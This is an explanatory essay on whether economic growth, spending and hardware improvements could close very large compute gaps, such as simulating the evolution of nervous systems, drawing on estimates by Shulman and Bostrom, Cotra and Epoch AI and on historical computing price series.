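# Can economic growth and very large investment close big gaps in computing power? Growth compared with the physical limits of hardware

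## What a compute gap is and what could close it

A compute gap is the ratio between the amount of calculation a task needs and the amount available. The ratio is small for most tasks, or soon will be, but for a few proposed computations it is so large that people state it in factors of ten. A standard example is simulating evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a computer that repeated the search might produce intelligence too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, performed 10^16. They wrote that "even a century of continued Moore's law" would not close the gap.

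Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name, as here, for the general growth in what computers can do. Commodity computers at the time took about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, so a century at that rate would bring 14.9 factors of ten. The gap ranged from 15 to 28 factors of ten, so a century of growth would fall just short of closing it at the low end and far short at the high end.

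Shulman and Bostrom added that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could contribute "only a few more orders of magnitude", but gave no calculation. Their estimate is hard to dispute over a decade or two but less obvious over several centuries, because a growing economy can buy far more machines, and a society that wanted the result enough could spend much more of its income on them. How much of the gap could growth and spending close, and how much would require better hardware, which physics limits?

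### Units

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Totals are given in FLOP, and rates in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Many older papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's, write "FLOPS" for the rate. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so their low figure of 10^31 FLOP/s, sustained for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^38 FLOP. Confusing the two units for a year-long run therefore produces an error of more than seven orders of magnitude.

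An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. When gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add, so a thousandfold gain followed by a tenfold gain is four orders of magnitude. A doubling is about 0.3 of an order.

The standard unit of comparison for AI hardware is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks computing and AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, as its *AI Chip Sales* explains. Halving the digits usually doubles a chip's speed, so the ratio between two chips is much the same at 16 bits. Real work runs slower than the peak speed on a specification sheet, so every FLOP/s figure for a stock of chips is an upper limit.

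Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the price of an H100 as more than $20,000, so a dollar buys at most 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Part of that price is profit. The same document puts the production cost of Nvidia's newer and faster B200 at only around $6,000. But a chip also needs servers, cables, cooling and a building. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, holds the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, a dollar buys 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If the hardware runs at full speed for five years, that dollar yields a total of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

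Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule (FLOP/J). A watt is one joule per second, so a machine's efficiency is its FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts. That is 845 watts per H100-equivalent, or about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

### Two ways to count the same machines

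Nearly every projection of future compute rests on one of two identities. In money:

compute = output × spending share × FLOP per dollar

Output is what a country or the world produces in a year, and the spending share is the fraction of it that goes on compute. The result is the number of operations that one year's purchases will perform over their working life. In physics:

compute = power × share of power used for computing × FLOP per joule × time

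Power here means the total supply, in watts. Both equations are true by definition, and both describe the same machines, since every purchased chip also needs power to run. A projection in dollars therefore implies one in watts, which a reader can calculate to check whether it is possible.

Epoch AI has done this for one company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rented at the end of 2025 had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. From that figure, the power needs of Nvidia's chips and a guess at the mix of chip models, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) derives a fleet of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16 billion, and dividing that by plausible hourly rents gives a broadly similar fleet. A rough calculation shows how the spending and fleet figures fit together.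 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the fleet at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so the average over 2025 was somewhere near one million. A million chips running for 8,760 hours make 8.8 billion chip-hours, so $16 billion works out at about $1.80 an hour, which is a believable rent.

For the distant future, the two counts can differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Suppose a projection based only on economic growth gives 10^15 times as much compute. At the same energy efficiency, the machines would draw 3 × 10^25 watts, about 8% of the sun's total power output. The money identity would not reveal this problem because it does not include energy.

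Electricity is also part of the cost of computing, though for now a small part. An H100-equivalent drawing 1.1 kilowatts, OpenAI's average, uses about 48,000 kilowatt-hours in five years. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs under $4,000, compared with $50,000 for the hardware. Hardware could become roughly ten times cheaper before electricity cost more than it did. After that, cheaper hardware would help less and less, and FLOP per dollar could keep rising only if FLOP per joule also rose or electricity became cheaper.

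### What growth, spending and hardware can each give

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year takes 1 / log10(1 + g) years to grow tenfold. For 3% growth, log10(1.03) is 0.0128, and the answer is 78 years. Applied to the terms of the money identity, with the 15 orders that separated the K computer from Shulman and Bostrom's low figure as the test case, the formula gives these times:

| Term | Change | Years per order of magnitude | Years for 15 orders |
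|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2% a year | 116 | 1,744 |
| Output | 3% a year | 78 | about 1,170 |
| Price-performance | 1.35-fold a year | 7.7 | 115 |
| Price-performance | 1.5-fold a year | 5.7 | 85 |
| Spending share | from 1% to 100% | two orders, once | out of reach |

The last column assumes that each trend could last that long, which is a strong assumption. Growth of 3% for 1,170 years would make the economy 10^15 times its present size. In the long run, price-performance depends on energy efficiency, which has a ceiling for ordinary chips because erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit).

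The price-performance rates are in line with recent estimates. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the gain in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At these rates, better hardware delivers a tenfold increase in compute about 9 to 14 times faster than 3% economic growth does.

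Unlike the other terms, the spending share cannot exceed one. Raising it from 1% to 10% of output gains one order of magnitude, and gaining a second would take the economy's entire output. Yet the spending share can rise faster than the other terms can, and recently it has. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Starting from a 1% share, spending growing at that pace would consume all the output of a static world economy in about five years. Epoch AI reaches a similar view from the industry's accounts. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's AI chips, continued fourfold growth in their compute would require spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

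When several terms change together, their rates in orders of magnitude per year add. Output growing at 3% a year contributes 0.013 of an order each year and price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year contributes 0.130, so output growth supplies about 9% of the combined rate. Closing a gap of fifteen orders then takes 105 years, compared with 115 from price-performance gains alone. If the spending share also rose from 1% to 100% over that period, the time would fall to 91 years, 24 less than with price-performance gains alone.

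That modest saving depends on hardware improving throughout. Suppose instead that price-performance improved by five orders of magnitude and then stopped. Raising the spending share to its absurd maximum could add two more orders, and growth would have to supply the remaining eight. That would take about 620 years at 3% a year, or about 930 at 2%. Growth therefore contributes little until hardware stops improving, after which it becomes decisive. The point at which hardware stops improving affects the answer more than any other number in the calculation.

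Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs but leave the number available unchanged. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. They multiply this by the gains from investment and hardware, and find that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Before that figure is rounded, the three rates would yield 10.5 orders of magnitude in a decade, 4.8 of them from algorithms. A forecast of effective compute is therefore much higher than a forecast of physical compute, and a reader has to remove the algorithmic gains before comparing the two.

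### Where computing stands in late 2026

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. The largest one that Epoch AI has estimated used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Its predecessor, Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have very likely taken place since Grok 4, but developers now disclose little about their training. If the growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, about fivefold a year, continued after Grok 4, the largest run by late 2026 would be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

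The world's stock of AI chips is far larger than any one run requires. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already installed and running. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported the newest figure for 2026 in November, when computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the 16 million sold by the third quarter of 2025 by that growth rate gives about 42 million by the autumn of 2026, but this extrapolates from two rounded numbers and could be off by several million.

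| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP in a year at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest data centre | 1.5 million | 1.5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^28 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.7 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Five leading developers together, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 6 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^29 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^29 |
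| All AI chips sold by autumn 2026 (extrapolated) | 42 million | 4 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Running at peak speed, the world's stock of AI chips in autumn 2026 could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over three hours. In a year, it could perform more than 1,000 times as many operations as that run took. The size of a compute gap therefore depends heavily on what counts as available. An estimate that starts from the largest training run will show a gap about 1,000 times larger than one that starts from a year's use of all AI chips.

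The spending share is already close to the 1% used above. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In the United States, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $1 trillion would buy 20 million of them. The count of chips suggests that manufacturers sold about 26 million in the year to autumn 2026. The two estimates differ by about a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is good agreement given how little they have in common.

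Colossus 2 is just under 10 orders of magnitude short of Shulman and Bostrom's low figure, while the K computer was 15 short. The whole stock of AI chips is between 8 and 9 orders short of the low figure and between 21 and 22 short of the high one. The leading single site has gained about five orders in some fourteen years, while the trend Shulman and Bostrom quoted for commodity computers would have produced only two. Larger budgets, chips specialised for AI and lower-precision arithmetic account for much of the difference. The K computer's rating was for 64-bit numbers, and the H100's is for 16-bit ones. These gains are hard to repeat, because each further halving of the number of bits adds at most about 0.3 of an order, and raising the spending share can add only two more orders.

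## Estimates of the compute needed to repeat evolution

Those distances all start from the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 10^31 FLOP/s. Their stated inputs give a figure about 1,000 times higher, which widens the gap by the same factor.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom limited their calculation to nervous systems. Engineers can run computers on mains electricity, so they need not repeat the evolution of a cell's energy supply, which may account for much of what natural selection did. But to judge a simulated animal's fitness, they would probably have to simulate its brain as it develops and learns, so the compute needed depends on the number of neurons.

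The world has about 10^19 insects. A fruit fly has 10^5 neurons, a honeybee nearly 10^6 and many smaller insects only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is a deliberately generous assumption, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom added one order of magnitude for birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans to reach 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons together.

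The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple model of one neuron | 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 |

Finally, fitting a billion years into one year means running the simulation 10^9 times faster than life. The required speed is then:

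10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

With the most detailed neuron model, this gives 10^44 FLOP/s, which matches the paper's figure. With the model that needs the least compute, it gives 10^34 FLOP/s, but the paper's figure is 10^31. Getting 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, but the paper does not show this step.

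The correction strengthens their conclusion. A century of Moore's law would have fallen only about six months short of the printed low end, but closing the corrected gap of 18 orders of magnitude would take 121 years. Today's machines are also further away. Colossus 2 is almost 13 orders of magnitude short of 10^34 FLOP/s, and the whole stock of AI chips is between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude short.

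The one-year deadline affects only the required computing speed. The corrected low-end estimate is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total, whether the run lasts a year or a century.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached nearly the same total by a different method. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, was the compute performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were probably tiny, so she used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment, and she assumed that each performs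 10^4 FLOP/s, since the best-studied species has some 7,500 synapses.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is within half an order of magnitude of the corrected low end and more than two orders above the printed low end. One count uses insects and the other worms, so their agreement is some evidence that 10^34 FLOP/s is the right reading of Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, though it does not make either count precise. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she gave it a spread of about five orders of magnitude, extending further below the centre than above it. She thought engineers could probably do better than evolution, but she kept the centre at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons.

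*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, mistakenly gives this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, while her report has 10^41. The error does not matter for the forecast, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and, as Alexander notes, her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. It matters a good deal when measuring a compute gap, since four orders of magnitude take about 310 years of economic growth at 3% a year.

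### Shorter histories and energy budgets

A search might not have to cover the whole history of animals. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, starts from a single human life. A brain that performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The essay then considers three populations of increasing size:

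- 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals, roughly recent human history, at 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP;
- 100,000 generations of a million, for the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, at 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP;
- a million generations of a billion, for the evolution of mammals, at 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP.

These ranges look about two orders of magnitude too high for their inputs. Ten million individuals at 10^24 FLOP each make 10^31 FLOP, which should be the middle of the first range but is its lower end. The other two ranges are off by the same amount. Using the shortest history also assumes a great deal, because the people who lived through it already had human brains. It is a realistic target only for someone who starts with a design close to the human brain or can make evolution work much faster.

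Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI and computing, avoided counting animals at all. Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe his method, which treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At the Landauer limit, and at a temperature of 3 kelvin, that energy could erase about 10^47 bits. Erdil then made four deductions:

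- two to three orders, because one FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four to five, because real systems work far from the limit;
- two to three, because evolution used little of the energy;
- two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. His deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

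Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain, or of a whole human body. They reasoned that people get more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces, so the result should still be an upper bound. This gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 1.7 × 10^40 using the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were about three orders of magnitude lower.

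Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers do not follow from the method they describe. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Erdil's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound is more than six orders of magnitude lower, so their model must contain a further large deduction, presumably for sunlight that never powered a nervous system. A deduction of this kind is reasonable, but its size is uncertain, and how close their estimate comes to Cotra's depends on that size. Their estimate is therefore weak support for 10^41 FLOP.

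The table converts these estimates to total FLOP. The last column compares them with the 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP that the world's AI chips, as of autumn 2026, could perform in a year at peak speed.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10^38 | 8.4 |
| The same, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 | 11.4 |
| The same, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 21.4 |
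| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10.9 |
| *Simplified bio-anchors*, recent humans | 10^31 to 10^35 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| The same, *Homo sapiens* | 10^35 to 10^39 | 4.9 to 8.9 |
| The same, mammals | 10^39 to 10^43 | 8.9 to 12.9 |
| Erdil, energy budget | 10^45 | 14.9 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 1.7 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | 10.1 to 10.7 |
| The same, best guesses | 1.8 × 10^37 to 8.7 × 10^37 | 7.1 to 7.8 |

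A fair central estimate of the compute needed to repeat the entire evolution of nervous systems is 10^41 FLOP, about 11 orders of magnitude more than all the world's AI chips perform in a year. If price-performance kept improving 1.35-fold a year, hardware alone would close that gap in about 85 years. Economic growth of 3% a year would take about 860 years to close it.

### The cost of an environment

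Estimates based on neuron counts leave out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected could be a serious omission. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation must also compute the environment, much as a Go program must keep track of the board. If simulating the environment takes more compute than simulating the brains, the evolution anchor is too low by an unknown amount.

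Sempere suggested two existing simulations for comparison, and Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much compute each would need to run for 10^16 seconds. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, for a total of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A supercomputer model of the Earth's atmosphere runs at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, for a total of 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals are more than 11 orders of magnitude below the compute needed to simulate the brains, so simulating the environment at this level of detail would add almost nothing to the overall requirement.

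But an atmospheric model contains no leaves or worms, and one copy of Minecraft would not hold 10^21 animals. Simulating a separate Minecraft-sized world for each of Cotra's nematodes would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than simulating their nervous systems. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated the compute needed to simulate every atom. The estimate starts with ten billion people of 10^28 atoms each and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one FLOP/s per atom, the total over the same period is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one FLOP/s per atom much too low, since atoms interact, and the factor of a million arbitrary.

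Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the problem and thought that simple environments might be enough. AI programs often develop in abstract worlds, such as games or symbolic mathematics, and testing an animal's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. They also doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. Giving the simulated creatures robot bodies in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but could take millions of years.

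Simulating a fairly detailed environment would also add little to the compute needed to simulate brains. In Cotra's estimate, the brains of our evolutionary ancestors together performed 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Using the same amount of compute again for the environment would double the total, an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

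This makes it plausible that a simplified environment would need little compute, but using one gives up much of the anchor's appeal. Evolution is known to have produced intelligence on the real Earth, and nobody knows whether it would do so in a simplified world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed environment that would be enough. They gave up, partly because any answer would rest on speculation about what might work rather than on what evolution actually needed. A faithful copy of Earth would keep the precedent but, unlike a simplified environment, has no clear limit on the compute it would need.

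Evolution's success on Earth may be a misleading precedent. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however rarely that happens, so the odds cannot be inferred from Earth's history. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, most faithful simulations would fail too, and someone would have to run many of them. Shulman and Bostrom pointed to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose considerable intelligence evolved separately from ours, as evidence against some of the ways humans could have been lucky. But all these animals share an ancestor with a nervous system, and the evolution of nervous systems could have been the improbable step. Erdil estimated that correcting for such luck adds at most six orders of magnitude, and nothing if the abilities that matter all appeared within the past 10 million years. His estimate depends on a particular model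 of how often civilisations arise in the universe.

### Savings from a better search

Other considerations lower the requirement, perhaps by much more. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and many environments select against large brains because they use energy and take time to mature. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and gets stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. Much of it consists of contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Cotra adds that food and space determined the size of animal populations, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also strongly influenced which animals survived, whereas a designer could test directly for the desired abilities.

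Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying how many. They offered 5, 10 or 25 as possibilities. Applied to the corrected low end of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, these have very different consequences:

- Saving 5 orders leaves 3 × 10^36 FLOP, still more than six orders beyond a year's use of all AI chips.
- Saving 10 leaves 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which today's chips could perform in about 24 years.
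- Saving 25 leaves 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or half a minute's work for one H100.

It is not credible that evolving intelligence would take only half a minute on one chip, so a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only if the starting estimate is much higher. Reducing the high-end estimate of 3 × 10^51 FLOP by that much leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4.

Neither economic growth nor the two orders of magnitude by which the spending share could still rise can compensate for uncertainty on this scale. The difference between saving 5 orders of magnitude and saving 25 equals about 1,560 years of growth at 3%. The choice between the simplest and the most detailed model of a neuron makes a difference of another ten orders, or 780 years. Growth and spending could decide whether the project is feasible only if better methods had already narrowed the gap to a few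 orders, and no one can say in advance whether they will.

### How much compute AI has needed so far

AI developers have made great progress with far less compute than these totals. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 equal 50 seconds of evolution. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, though the word "most" allows for larger models that used more.

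Cotra made a similar comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less compute than one second of evolution. If evolution were a good guide to how much compute abilities require, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

The compute used in a single human lifetime has so far been a closer guide to AI training compute than estimates for evolution. A lifetime uses an estimated 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and current training runs exceed that by a few orders of magnitude at most. Cotra's version of the lifetime estimate allowed for less efficient learning and centred on about 10^27 FLOP, but she gave it a weight of only 5%.

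The comparison with evolution is somewhat unfair because language models learn from text that people wrote, while evolution had to produce human intelligence without such help. Anyone who wants a capable AI system can use that text instead of repeating evolution's search. The gap of 11 orders of magnitude remains for projects that aim to repeat evolution, for example to find out how often it produces intelligence. Measuring that frequency would require many runs, and each tenfold increase in their number would widen the gap by another order of magnitude.

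## Historical data on computing prices, spending and output

Since 1946 the cost of a calculation has fallen by about 14 orders of magnitude. A year's work by today's AI chips is 11 orders of magnitude short of the central estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution, so a gap of this size has closed before. Price records show how fast this happened, and together with spending data they show how much of the growth in computing power came from better hardware and how much from larger budgets.

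### Nordhaus's long series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 computing devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked several tests. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For early computers, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers, and for later ones, scores on standard sets of programs.

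He then calculated the hourly cost of each machine by charging 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs. A $1,000 machine therefore costs 10 cents an hour before operating costs. Finally, he adjusted for general inflation.

Linking so many tests could let small errors build up. As a check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary PC. The PC was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person by this direct test and 4.1 × 10^11 times as fast by the linked index. Those results are very close for a comparison across more than 11 orders of magnitude.

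By Nordhaus's measure, computing became 7.1 × 10^12 times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after about 1944. Before that, gains averaged around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. The cost fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, so 64% means a dollar bought e^0.64, or 1.9, times as much each year. Dividing a logarithmic rate by 2.303 gives orders of magnitude per year, so a tenfold gain took 6.2 years between 1945 and 1980 and 3.6 years after 1980.

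The pace varied a good deal within those periods. At the 1975–1985 rate, a tenfold gain would have taken almost 11 years, while in the following decade it took about three. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, which his other calculations date to the 1960s and 1970s.

He also found that the price of computing in hours of work fell by a factor of 7.3 × 10^13 over a century and a half. Economic growth, by raising real wages, accounts for about a factor of ten of this fall, and better machines account for the rest, a factor of nearly 10^13.

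### Later series and why they disagree

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They found that costs kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, then fell more slowly. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power. Once they lost that ability, chips improved more slowly at completing a single task, but the number of tasks they could complete at the same time kept rising at about the old rate for another decade.

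In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), the research group AI Impacts compared four efforts to measure long-run trends in computing prices. It concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. Since the 1940s, a tenfold gain had taken longer on average, about five years measured in instructions per second and 7.7 years measured in FLOP/s. The four efforts are not fully independent. Two of them, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, relied on data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A third used a list compiled by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used in 2007. The fourth was a Wikipedia table whose latest price was more than ten times lower than any that AI Impacts could find.

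For graphics processing units (GPUs), the family of chips that includes the H100, AI Impacts found much slower progress between 2011 and 2017. A tenfold gain at that pace would take 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI later examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and estimated 8.2 years for the same gain. At the pace shown in its newest series, which covers 2023 to 2025, it would take 5.8 years.

| Series | Period | Years per order of magnitude |
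|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | 6.2 |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | 3.6 |
| AI Impacts, instructions per second | 1940s–2014 | about 5 |
| AI Impacts, FLOP/s | 1940s–2000s | 7.7 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest GPUs | 2011–2017 | 10 to 16 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 9.8 |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip sold | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

The speed-up, near stall and recovery that appear from top to bottom of the table are partly real and partly a result of which chips were chosen. AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing on the market. When Epoch AI restricted itself to the best value available each month, its estimate rose to 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range.

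Number precision has a larger effect. A 2019 analysis cited by Epoch AI put the time for a tenfold gain at 14.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit, and 6.1 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. The last figure is based on only nine chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance throughout, which keeps the comparison consistent but misses most of recent chips' AI performance. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second in its general-purpose circuits, against 990 trillion 16-bit operations in the circuits designed for AI. Epoch AI's newest series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

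Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over a few years. Epoch AI calculated that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 with that adjustment and 45% without it. The adjustment matters more over 80 years, because US prices have risen about 17-fold since 1946, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The choice of price index is debatable. Our World in Data debated it at length and settled on consumer prices, which measure what else the money could have bought. An index for the computer industry would remove part of the price fall that the series is meant to record. Epoch AI has used an industry index in another comparison, which also includes the cost of the server around each chip.

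Prices for buying and renting can diverge too. AI Impacts estimated that in 2015, renting computers in the cloud cost around 100 times as much as getting the same computation in other ways. Today the two prices are close. An H100 rented for $1.50 an hour supplies up to 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and one bought at New Carlisle's full cost supplies about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over five years. A series that switches between purchase prices and rents could therefore contain a jump unrelated to technology.

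Vendors' profit margins create similar jumps. Epoch AI values the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. It values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. This inflates the apparent cost-effectiveness of Google's v6e chip, which is almost six times that of Nvidia's H100. Without the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, average performance per dollar would still have risen by about 81% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 91% for all chips.

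Margins could also fall. Epoch AI uses a price of $37,000 for Nvidia's B200, about six times its production cost. Selling it at cost would give a one-time gain of 0.8 orders of magnitude in computing power per dollar.

### One training run priced in 1946, 2012 and 2026

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this history to a single task in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s). The group asked what 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a leading AI model, would have cost on the hardware of three different years.

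| Year | Hardware | Assumptions | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 500 FLOP/s at full use for nine years | $9 × 10^21 |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 25% use for seven years | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100s | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 40% use, $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

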